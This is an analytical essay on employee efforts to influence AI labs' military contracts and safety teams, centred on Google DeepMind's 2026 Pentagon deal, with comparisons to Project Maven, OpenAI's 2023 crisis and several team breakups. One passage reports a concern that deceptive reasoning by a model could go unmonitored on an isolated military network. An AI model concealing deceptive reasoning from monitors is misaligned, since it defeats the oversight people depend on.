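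Transformer later reported similar assurances, but its source was an unnamed DeepMind researcher who may have been Turner. The managers may well have believed what they told Turner. Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Google's proposed deal included conditions similar to Anthropic's. Whether or not the managers were sincere, such a promise gives worried employees a reason to wait while negotiations continue.

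### A 25-page counteroffer

Turner also prepared for the possibility that Dean would agree to confront Pichai. If Dean simply asked Google not to sign a bad deal, Turner thought, Google would sign a bad deal with better wording. So he took vacation days and wrote a 25-page framework with contract language that Google could offer instead. It had two main rules:

- The military could not use Google's AI to select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each engagement. A neutral auditor would check compliance. Missile defence and logistics were exempt.
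- Nobody could use the AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people who were not already under investigation. This covered people of every nationality, with extra protection for anyone in the United States.

If the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use", Google would ask to see the legal memos supporting each intended use and decline any use that broke its rules.

Turner proposed a seven-member review body, appointed by the chief scientist, to advise on contracts. He tried to make the plan easy to accept. Google's cloud business would get two seats, and the body could delay a deal by no more than ten days. Leadership could overrule it, but each override would appear in a yearly report to all AI employees. He also included some provisions so that he could give them up in bargaining. Turner sought comments from experts in military and surveillance law, and one called the framework "actually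 pretty good".

The review body was a modest request, since it could only advise. The contract terms were much more ambitious, going further than those the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for. Turner himself accepts that the Pentagon would have refused them. Adopting the framework therefore meant being ready to lose the contract, and Pichai would have to make that decision.

### The lunch and the direct message

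Turner met Dean for lunch on 17 March. Several senior employees had already signalled that they would back Dean if he took a stand with Pichai. Turner proposed that Dean head the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner has kept the rest of the conversation private.

He then spent a week trying to send the framework up through management. On 1 April he gave up and messaged Hassabis directly. Hassabis told him to have two senior people in DeepMind's policy group evaluate it, which was the furthest the framework got.

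The two policy officials read Turner's message and didn't reply. When he reminded them, one passed him to more junior staff, who seemed enthusiastic but told him he wouldn't hear back for months. The Pentagon had given its AI suppliers until early July to accept "any lawful use", so Google could sign at any time. Turner went back to the senior officials and asked them to decide whether Hassabis should see the framework again. He offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer their questions, but they didn't reply.

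Turner concedes there may have been a legitimate complication he didn't know about. But the chief executive had asked for an evaluation, and Turner never received one.

### The letter and the signing

On Monday 27 April, more than 600 employees sent Pichai a simpler request, to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that more than 20 directors and vice-presidents had signed. The signatories argued that harmful uses on a classified network could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them" (quoted in Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*). Turner signed the letter, though he would have set a different limit.

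Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) made the letter public around noon in Washington. Reported signature counts start at about 560 and vary because people kept adding their names. Google signed the contract a few hours after the letter appeared, at 4 p.m., according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Other outlets, including The Next Web, put the signing on the next day, Tuesday, probably because the news broke then. Google and the Pentagon must have settled most of the terms before the letter came out, so it was probably too late to change them.

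Google made no internal announcement. Turner found out at 11:45 p.m. from a group chat. Transformer reports that Monday's staff newsletter carried a note from Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, supporting a "consensus" on lawful use of AI. It did not mention a contract.

The deal amended a $200 million contract that Google already had, as eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) reports. Press reports quote or describe these terms:

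- The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".
- Both sides agree that the Pentagon "should not" use the system for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons unless people suitably supervise and control it.
- Google gets no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.
- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

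Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, wrote that the phrase "should not" imposes "no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon". He also told Fortune that Google would have to remove any technical safeguard that blocked something lawful the government wanted to do. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an academic who judged Google's terms "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so the rest could weaken its protections too.

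Turner also objected, drawing on his own field, that Google can't check a model's written reasoning for signs of deception when the model runs on an isolated military network. He doubted that the military would have people trained to do it.

### Google's case for signing

Hassabis had explained his reasons well before Turner's campaign. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), he argued that many companies and countries had gained capable models since 2018, so one company's refusal no longer kept the technology from anyone. He believed that democratic values were under threat and that Google had a duty to help where it was unusually capable, especially in defending against cyber and biological attacks. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, and he was "very comfortable" that Google had the right committees and senior people to weigh hard cases.

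This followed from Hassabis's views on governance. He had once tried to give DeepMind a semi-independent legal structure, but Pichai refused. Hassabis later told his biographer, in a passage Turner quotes, that a governance board probably wouldn't do the right thing in a crisis, and that rules written years ahead tend to draw lines in the wrong places. He thought it was better to earn the trust of Google's leaders and be in the room when a safety question came up.

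By April 2026 Google had also seen the Pentagon label Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing similar terms, which OpenAI and xAI had accepted. Refusing could have cost Google a great deal of government business, and the Pentagon could have bought the same service elsewhere. The day after the signing, Walker defended the decision in a memo to staff, reported by the Financial Times. He wrote that working with governments on national security "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", a line repeated in TechYes' *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that the company still opposed using AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. A defender of the decision could add that courts and Congress,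 rather than a software supplier, should decide what an elected government may do.

This is a good case for working with the military but a weaker one for accepting these terms. Google could defend hospitals from hackers under a contract that ruled out autonomous targeting, if the Pentagon would sign one. Google's remaining test is whether the benefits substantially outweigh the harms, and nobody can judge that for uses the customer keeps secret.

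### "Nothing's changed about our principles"

Turner's account of the signing ends with Hassabis's remark that "nothing's changed about our principles". This order is misleading because Hassabis made the remark exactly a year earlier, on 27 April 2025, so he was not reacting to the contract. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) had asked him whether he had compromised on the promise Google made when it bought DeepMind. Hassabis replied that the fundamental principle had always been to weigh benefits against harms, with the benefits substantially greater.

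Hassabis was right that the 2018 document contained the weighing test, but it also contained the list of things Google would never do, and he had co-written the announcement of that list's removal. Turner argues that a principle is a promise you make in advance so that you can't talk yourself out of it later. By that definition, the list was a principle and the weighing test isn't. On his last day, Turner wrote in the discussion channel about the contradiction. Many colleagues wrote that they were disappointed, but Turner reports no answer from Hassabis.

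### The people who left

Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that his last day was 9 June. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system, resigned that month, and the headline of Collins (2026), *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, quotes his statement. As of mid-July, Turner knew of no other departures over the deal.

In August Dean left Google and Hassabis gave up the post of chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman. Turner wrote that Dean had honoured his pledge, but admitted that no public evidence tied the departure to the Pentagon contract. The contract probably had little to do with Dean's departure. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Dean was founding a company with three colleagues and that Google was investing in it.

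Two more researchers resigned in October. Andreas Kirsch, who had called himself "incredibly ashamed" when Google signed, told the BBC that the company's oversight was too weak for military and classified work, and that it seemed to have little knowledge of the Pentagon's uses of its AI and no power to veto them. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, left later that month. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had joined in 2023 to work on routing electricity through the grid. She stopped working the day after news of the April deal, taking sick leave and holiday. In her farewell letter she urged colleagues to "stay human".

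Liguori opposed Google's work for the Israeli military as well as the Pentagon contract, and she had come to doubt that general-purpose AI would do more good than harm. Better wording in April might therefore not have kept her at Google.

The Chinese-language report *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026) includes Google's reply to the BBC. A spokesperson said the company reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process, in line with its AI Principles, and gives staff safe channels to raise concerns. In the reply, Google announced no change to the contract.

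### Where the requests stopped

A request to leadership can fail at five points. The decision-maker may never hear it, or may hear it without anyone evaluating it. Leadership may refuse it, grant it only in nonbinding terms, or make a binding commitment and later reverse it. Google provides examples of nearly all five.

| Request | Who heard it | Who could grant it | What came back | Where it failed |
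|---|---|---|---|---|
| End sales to immigration agencies | Dean; Turner also emailed Pichai, Hassabis and Kurian | Pichai or Kurian | Dean's advice to email them; silence from the three | Not heard, or ignored |
| Support Anthropic publicly | Bengio, Russell and his association | The same people | A refusal from Bengio's office; a promised poll that never happened | Refused or dropped |
| File a court brief | Google's lawyers | Google's leadership | Google filed none | Refused in effect |
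| Stop a deal without firm limits | Dean | Pichai | Dean signed a brief for Anthropic | Unknown |
| Adopt the framework | Hassabis and policy staff | Pichai | Encouragement from junior staff, then silence | Not evaluated |
| Refuse classified work | Pichai, as addressee of the letter | Pichai | A signed contract the same day | Refused |
| Limit surveillance and weapons uses | Google's leadership | Google and the Pentagon | "Should not" | Granted without binding force |
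| Ban weapons work (2018) | Google's leadership | Google's leadership | A written rule, deleted in 2025 | Reversed |

The evidence is strongest for the reversal and the refusal, because anyone can compare the 2018 principles with the 2025 ones, and the letter with the contract. The non-binding limits are also documented, but it isn't clear that staff won them. Google may have asked for binding limits and failed to get them, or it may have copied the form of OpenAI's deal to calm its critics.

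The record suggests that Google failed to evaluate the framework. Nobody told Turner that it was unworkable or too expensive, so he had no objection to answer and no reason to revise it. This finding rests on his word, but his claim is specific and concerns a short series of messages, and Google could easily correct it if it were wrong.

The bigger problem was that the people who sympathised with Turner couldn't grant his request, and he never got an answer from Pichai, who could. Dean, Hassabis and the policy staff were all between him and Pichai, and each would have had to use up some of their own influence to take the request further. In 2026 they no longer had the written rule they could have cited before 2025, so they would have had to make the request a personal fight.

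Turner's account can't establish whether any of them did. He reasons that a resignation threat from Dean would have produced at least some binding terms, and infers that Dean never made one. Better terms may have been available, since OpenAI's contract seemed to include some guarantee on surveillance that Google's lacked. But the inference is weak, because Pichai could have decided that a fight with the government would hurt Google more than losing Dean. Dean may therefore have made the threat in private and been refused. Turner learned of one senior person who was working hard to stop the deal, and there may have been others he never heard about. His account also doesn't show whether Pichai read the emails, why the policy officials went quiet, or whether an ultimatum from Dean would have worked.

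It also reveals little about Google's formal review. On 11 February, two days after Turner first wrote to Dean, Google pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Bloomberg saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review, although Google's official reason was a lack of resources. So Google's reviewers could apparently still stop a project that was plainly a weapon. Their advice on the April contract, if anyone asked for it, is not public.

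## When petitions, resignation threats and unions move executives

In 2018, Google staff protested against a Pentagon contract called Project Maven, and the company let it lapse. In April 2026, 600 employees made a similar appeal, asking Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work.

A petition works when executives expect the signers to withhold something the company needs, such as their labour or their silence. If 100 researchers threaten to resign over a contract but executives expect only five to leave, they will weigh the contract against the loss of five people. Staff in the main campaigns since 2018 have had very different things to withhold.

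| Campaign | Demand | Staff involved | Duration | What staff could withhold | Outcome, and whether it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel the contract; never build warfare technology | Over 4,000 signed (about 5%); about a dozen resigned | Three months from first press reports | Some labour, and their silence | Contract not renewed; a ban on weapons work lasted until 2025 |
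| OpenAI, November 2023 | Reinstate Sam Altman; replace the board | Over 700 of about 770 (over 90%) | Five days | Nearly all the company's labour | Altman returned and still runs OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind letter, 2024 | End military access to its AI | Nearly 200 (about 5% of DeepMind) | Three months without a real answer | Little | Not granted |
| Microsoft, 2024–25 | End work for the Israeli military | Over 1,500 signed (under 1%) | Over a year | Their silence | One military unit lost some services; other work continued |
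| Google and OpenAI joint letter, February 2026 | Refuse Pentagon terms on surveillance and weapons | Over 300 at Google (under 1%) and 60 at OpenAI (a few per cent at most) in the first days | Days at OpenAI, two months at Google | Little | Both companies signed contracts |
| DeepMind union, 2025–26 | Recognition; a right to refuse work | Would cover 1,000 to 1,200; membership not public | Since February 2025 | Labour, through lawful strikes | Ballot still ahead in December 2026 |

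### Project Maven

In September 2017, Google signed the 18-month Maven contract to supply AI tools for analysing drone footage. Fortune (2018) reported that the contract was part of a push by Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, into government sales, which Amazon and Microsoft dominated.

Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed the contract in March 2018. Staff wrote to Pichai asking him to cancel it and to promise that Google would never build warfare technology. Fortune reported more than 4,000 signatures and at least a dozen resignations, while Firstpost reported 4,600 signatures and 13 resignations.

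On 1 June Greene told the cloud division that there would be "no follow-on to Maven". Google kept working on the project until March 2019, and according to The Intercept (2018) it had not ruled out other military AI contracts. A week after Greene's announcement, Google published its AI Principles, which included the ban on weapons work.

This win shaped Google's behaviour for several years. In October 2018 the company cited the principles when it stopped competing for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, though it also lacked some required security certifications. The win did less to restrain the Pentagon, which carried on with other suppliers. Computer Weekly notes that the military has reportedly used Maven for targeting in the Iran war.

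### Why Google gave way in 2018

Google's Maven contract was worth around $15 million, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). That was more than the $9 million executives had once mentioned, but very little for a company with revenue above $100 billion. Internal emails described Maven as a gateway to further military and intelligence work, so giving it up also meant giving up a possible line of business. But potential revenue is easier to give up than existing revenue, and Google could let the contract expire without breaking a promise to its customer.

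Bad publicity probably mattered more. Greene told staff that the backlash had been bad for the company. This is largely consistent with the view that the protest worked, because the protest produced much of the publicity. A DeepMind researcher quoted in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said that employees' leverage had never been very direct and had always worked by making a controversial project more trouble than it was worth.

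Google signed in April 2026 despite plenty of publicity, so publicity can't be the whole explanation. Timing was one difference. In 2018 staff had three months to build pressure before Greene's decision, whereas in 2026 their letter became public a few hours before the signing.

The government's behaviour seems a bigger difference between 2018 and 2026 than the AI race. Nobody threatened to punish Google for leaving Maven, but by April 2026 Google had seen the Pentagon blacklist Anthropic. The AI race was weaker in 2018, when no chatbot threatened Google's search business, but Google gave up Maven even though it was well behind Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing and badly wanted government customers.

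Staff also had more bargaining power in 2018. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had since weakened it. Organising became harder too, because Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, a source told Fortune (2026).

Google employees can still organise in large numbers when their jobs are at stake. In July 2026 more than 4,500 of them signed a petition for protection against layoffs, the subject of TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections*. The letter against military work had about a thousand signatures in early May. (Google's workforce has more than doubled since 2018, so even the layoff petition drew a smaller share of staff than Maven did.)

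All of these things changed between 2018 and 2026, so comparing the two campaigns can't show how much each change mattered. My best reading is that Google faced a damaging scandal in 2018 and could end it without giving up much, while in 2026 ending the dispute would have meant giving up a lot. Google's withdrawal from the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest in February 2026 fits this explanation, because the company could leave before it had a contract to lose.

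### Five days at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. By Monday most of the staff had signed a letter telling the board to reinstate him and resign, or they might leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary led by Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. By Wednesday OpenAI had announced Altman's return and a new board that kept only one of the directors who had removed him.

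The threat to resign was very credible. Microsoft said it had a job for everyone, so signers did not have to risk unemployment, and a mass departure would have left OpenAI with hardly anyone to run its models. The threat was also partly a bluff. An employee told Business Insider weeks later that nobody had wanted to go to Microsoft. But the board could not test whether employees would leave without risking the whole company.

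The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been preparing to let them sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Many surely also trusted Altman, or thought the directors had been reckless to remove him with so little explanation. These were all reasons to sign, so the signatures don't show how much each one mattered. Microsoft and the main investors wanted Altman back too.

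This success is awkward for responsible AI teams because staff used their power against the board, the one check on OpenAI's chief executive. The episode is good evidence that employees can defeat a board when doing so is in their financial interest and the company's largest investor supports them, but weak evidence that they would give up a share sale to delay a dangerous model.

### Letters without a threat

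On 16 May 2024, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter about military contracts, as Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that August. They wanted leadership to investigate whether armed forces and weapons makers were using Google's cloud, to cut off any that had access to DeepMind's technology, and to create a body to prevent such use in future.

At a town hall in June, Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and pointed to the terms Google's cloud customers must follow. Four signatories told TIME they had received no meaningful response. The letter contained no threats, and about 5% of staff had signed it.

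Nine months later Google deleted its ban on weapons work. Several hundred employees signed a petition against the change, and Google ignored it, according to a DeepMind employee writing for ZNetwork. The employee also says Google made the change without input from DeepMind's safety and responsibility team.

Employees at different companies sign joint letters to stop executives from using the excuse that a rival will do the work anyway. In January 2026, hundreds of technology workers publicly urged their chief executives to stop supplying immigration enforcement agencies, but Google kept selling them cloud services.

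At the end of February, while the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic, employees of Google and OpenAI published *We Will Not Be Divided*, which asked both companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The idea was good, because if staff at both companies had been ready to stop work, neither leadership could have counted on the other to give in.

But the signers were a small minority, and the anonymous ones could not easily threaten to resign. OpenAI made its own Pentagon deal anyway. It added firmer wording on surveillance a few days later, after criticism from customers as well as staff, so the letter may have contributed to that change.

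### Microsoft's partial cut-off

At Microsoft, a smaller share of the workforce won more from executives. No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former employees, spent more than a year demanding that Microsoft end its work for the Israeli military (Azure is Microsoft's cloud service). The organisers say more than 1,500 employees signed their petition. Some interrupted executives' speeches. Microsoft dismissed several of them, including four people in August 2025 after a protest camp on its campus and a sit-in at president Brad Smith's office.

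In May 2025 Microsoft said its reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. That August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Their reporting drew on leaked Microsoft documents and sources inside the company.

Microsoft opened another review, and on 25 September Smith announced that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He credited the Guardian's reporting and said Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

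The leaks probably achieved more than the interrupted speeches. Microsoft had resisted the protesters' general demand for a year, but it acted within two months of the emergence of detailed evidence that a customer was breaking an existing rule. The protests may still have helped by keeping attention on the subject and encouraging insiders to talk.

Microsoft's concession was narrow. The company kept its other business with the Israeli military, and the Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out within days of the August article.

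### Do scarce researchers hold unusual power?

Many people argue that AI researchers have more power than these results suggest. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, bases this argument on supply and demand. It cites an experienced technologist who once estimated that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That number has since grown, but the best researchers can earn $5 million or more a year, and a lab that loses them can't train replacements quickly.

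The essay also describes limits on this power. Executives control the budgets for training runs, which can cost billions of dollars. People who resign because they cannot change a company's direction are replaced by others, often with similar ideas.

The scarcity of AI researchers makes a walkout more damaging, but it may also make one less likely, because a researcher earning millions has a lot to lose. Brookings concedes that the line between worker and owner is blurred at AI labs. The easiest way to quit is to join a competitor, but Nolan reported that by May 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to Pentagon contracts similar to Google's. A DeepMind researcher who objected to these contracts on principle could go to Anthropic or leave the frontier labs.

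Employees with the scarcest skills are a small part of the workforce. If Alex Turner was right about which employees Google could do without, a short list of their names may worry executives more than a long petition. But they would have to agree among themselves, and they may disagree about military work as much as anyone else.

OpenAI in 2023 is the one clear case of a lab's researchers acting together and winning quickly, and they had to sacrifice little. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for something that some of its signatories' own leaders supported. The researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic did give up their positions together, but they built a competitor rather than changing OpenAI's decisions from within. So the argument from scarce talent is right about how much damage researchers could do, but there is little evidence so far that they would accept a large personal loss to win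 a safety demand.

Their advantage may also be temporary. Supporters of the DeepMind union told Steinhorn that staff should organise now, before companies claim that AI can replace researchers too (*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026).

### The union drive at DeepMind

A union could make withholding labour less risky, because members would act together and British law protects many strikers from dismissal. In early May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition. DeepMind pointed out that its staff as a whole had not voted.

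The members wanted Google to end military use of its AI by the United States and Israel and to restore the ban on weapons work. They also asked for an independent ethics body and the right for each employee to refuse projects on moral grounds. The employee who wrote for ZNetwork also listed a demand for assurances about redundancies caused by automation.

Google declined to recognise the CWU and a second union, Unite, but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service (Muvija M, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026). The CWU welcomed the offer and said it expected a formal ballot in the coming months (CWU, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*, 2026).

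The talks produced no agreement, and on 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent tribunal that can require an employer to recognise a union. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026) summarises a report by WIRED, which saw the application. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Tom Hewett, a DeepMind spokesman, said the company had acted in good faith from the outset and had listened to employees on both sides.

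WIRED reported that about 1,000 people in product-focused roles were covered, while Steinhorn gives 1,200 for the London office. The number could change because the committee may have to decide which jobs belong in the group. The same two unions had already brought a case over Google UK, described in the Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025).

A change in the law in April 2026 made a ballot easier to win. According to *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), a union now needs only a simple majority of the votes cast. Previously, it also needed the support of 40% of everyone in the group. In a group of 1,200, that meant at least 480 votes in favour, whereas now 251 are enough if 500 people vote.

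Losing would delay another attempt, however. *Statutory Recognition*, the official guidance, explains that once the committee accepts an application, it cannot accept another from the same union for the same group of workers for three years. The CWU and Unite may also face competition for members. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices after the law gave unions a right of access.

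As of 1 December the ballot had not taken place and the organisers had not announced a date. They hoped that more than half the office would vote. Employees told Steinhorn that management had become more cautious since Sofia Liguori's public resignation. DeepMind was considering changing contract clauses that bar staff for life from disparaging it, which Wilkins (2026) covered in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*. Steinhorn's account is sympathetic to the union and relies on its supporters, so managers might describe their caution differently.

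Even a clear victory might not let the union bargain over military contracts. DeepMind argues that staff can bargain only over matters such as hours and holidays. The guidance largely supports this, because recognition ordered by the committee covers pay, hours and holidays. Google could agree to negotiate over military work, but the ballot would not force it to. British law also protects strikes only over employment matters such as conditions and duties, so a strike to cancel a Pentagon contract would be legally risky. A strike for the right to refuse work would probably be less risky, since it concerns the employees' own duties.

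The right to refuse would work best for jobs with an obvious military purpose. If Google asked an engineer to loosen Gemini's safety filters for the Pentagon, the engineer could say no. But someone improving Gemini's reasoning could avoid helping the Pentagon only by refusing to work on Gemini altogether. The employee writing for ZNetwork acknowledges that people can build AI that ends up in war without intending a military use.

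## Breaking up teams and moving their work elsewhere in the company

Staff need colleagues to run a campaign, and leadership decides who works with whom. Between 2022 and 2026, Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all broke up teams that looked for harm from the company's technology. The companies seldom called this a cut. Several said the staff would be more useful closer to the people building the products. As far as outsiders can tell, most of the staff kept a job at the company.

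| Date | Team | Size | What happened | Company's explanation | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Meta, Responsible Innovation | About two dozen | Meta dissolved it | Most members would do similar work elsewhere | Other teams, with no guarantee of a job |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | Microsoft, Ethics and Society | About 30 in 2020, then about 7, then none | Microsoft shrank it, then closed it | Responsibility was moving into product teams | Product teams and other parts of Microsoft |
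| November 2023 | Meta, Responsible AI | Not public | Meta split it up | To bring staff closer to core products | Generative AI products and AI infrastructure |
| January 2024 | Google, Responsible Innovation | About 30 | Google split it | The work would continue in a stronger form | About 90% of staff to trust and safety |
| May 2024 | OpenAI, Superalignment | Not public | OpenAI dissolved it after both leaders left | To integrate the work across research | Other research teams |
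| October 2024 | OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Not public | OpenAI disbanded it | Its leader was leaving | Partly to the chief economist; the rest not specified |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, Mission Alignment | 7 | OpenAI disbanded it | Members had moved to other roles | Other teams |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, all safety teams | Not public | OpenAI put them under a research executive | An earlier role in decisions, and better coordination | The research organisation |
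| July 2026 (disputed) | OpenAI, Preparedness | Not public | Disbanded, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI denies it | Streamlining, according to the same report | Separate leads for each type of risk |

The Wall Street Journal reported the first of these breakups, that of Meta's Responsible Innovation team, where engineers and ethicists worked with outside specialists to look for possible harm in new products. Meta's later Responsible AI team was already weak when the company split it up. ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well* relays earlier reports that a restructuring had left it a "shell of a team" with "little autonomy". Some of its members may well have had more influence after they joined the group building Meta's generative AI.

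According to WIRED's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, Google's Responsible Innovation team belonged to a compliance office in the global affairs division and carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, about 17 per member, including one of the chatbot Bard. Its founder, Jen Gennai, left her role in January 2024, and Google moved most of the staff to trust and safety, a team in the same division. They remained outside the product groups, but their new team's main job was to deal with abuse of existing products rather than to review plans for new ones.

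OpenAI has reorganised its safety work most often. Dave Willner stepped down as its head of trust and safety in July 2023. According to a report by The Information, summarised in *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), the company then stopped looking for a successor and replaced the division with three teams: Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness. OpenAI had promised Superalignment 20% of its computing power, but the team lasted until May 2024. Mathew, in *OpenAI dissolves high-profile safety team after chief scientist Ilya Sutskever’s exit*, describes it as "effectively dissolved" after both its leaders left.

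The AGI Readiness team had advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AI that matches human abilities. When its leader, Miles Brundage, left that October, some of its work passed to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but Brundage did not say where the other staff would go, Fortune (2024) reported.

The Mission Alignment team may have been a smaller loss, since it had only seven people, enough to promote a mission but hardly enough to keep all of OpenAI's models safe. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* says OpenAI created the team in 2024 to promote the company's mission of making powerful AI benefit everyone. OpenAI had described the team's purpose more ambitiously, as keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values" (quoted in Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*).

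### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

In 2020, Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* describes their work, drawing on interviews with current and former employees and a recording of a staff meeting. One former employee said product designers would read the AI principles written by the company's central Office of Responsible AI and say, "I don't know how this applies". The team showed them how to apply the principles, and wrote rules where none existed. It also made a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined how a product might hurt people.

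In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people. In the recorded meeting, John Montgomery, the corporate vice-president of AI, said the pressure from Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was "very very high" to move OpenAI's newest models "into customers hands at a very high speed". Because of this, he said, much of the team would move to other parts of the company.

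An employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, saying that Microsoft's products had done significant harm to society. He replied, "Can I reconsider? I don't think I will." He said that the pressures would be the same and that he could see things the team couldn't. When staff asked whether the team would disappear, he said it was "evolving" and that more of the work would happen inside the product teams.

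Most members transferred. Those who remained said there were too few of them to carry out their plans. On 6 March 2023, about five months after the meeting, Montgomery called them together again and told them that Microsoft was eliminating the team. The closure was part of a round of 10,000 layoffs.

In 2022 the team had tried to change the launch of Bing Image Creator, a tool that makes pictures from written descriptions using OpenAI's DALL-E. Testers had found that a prompt with an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. In a memo, the team proposed blocking the names of living artists and setting up a marketplace that would sell an artist's work when somebody searched for their name. Employees said Microsoft launched the tool in its test countries without doing either. Microsoft said it had modified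 the tool before launch in response to the memo. Both statements can be true if Microsoft made other changes.

Montgomery's remarks are unusually direct evidence that pressure to launch quickly can lead a company to break up a team. They explain the October cut better than the March closure. Microsoft had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. Seven salaries are very small by comparison, so saving money probably wasn't the only reason for the closure. Managers may have seen the team as a source of delay, or may simply have needed more people to cut in a very large layoff.

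He may still have been sincere in arguing for moving staff into product teams. About 20 people were transferred out of the team in October, and if they kept looking for harm in their new jobs, Microsoft got roughly what he described. Platformer's account doesn't cover their work after the transfer.

### OpenAI in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's reorganisation began the week it launched GPT-5.6. Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist and former head of Mission Alignment, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, told colleagues they were leaving. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, cited a staff memo by Mark Chen, the chief research officer, saying that Saachi Jain would temporarily replace Heidecke. The reorganisation put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who already led alignment research.

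Chen's stated reason was that OpenAI was training models much faster, that "release cycles have come down greatly in turn", and that coordinating safety work had become harder than ever. This is a good argument for the merger. If a model takes two months to build instead of a year, a safety team that waits for the finished model has very little time to test it. But Chen also confirmed in the memo that the company had shortened its release cycles, which safety staff tend to complain about.

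Axios reported that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, also left in July. It also cited a WIRED report that the alignment teams for the company's most powerful models were undergoing a messy reorganisation.

In August, the Financial Times reported that Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, had left after less than a year. *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*, in Tom's Guide, repeated the claim that she had been the company's only dedicated ethicist. If that is right and nobody replaced her, her departure ended OpenAI's dedicated ethics work, though it got less attention than the argument over Preparedness.

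That argument began on 17 August, when other outlets picked up the Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied it the next day. Engadget changed its story and apologised. Its *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) reports that the only change to the team is that Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February, no longer leads it. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated an article based on it that afternoon.

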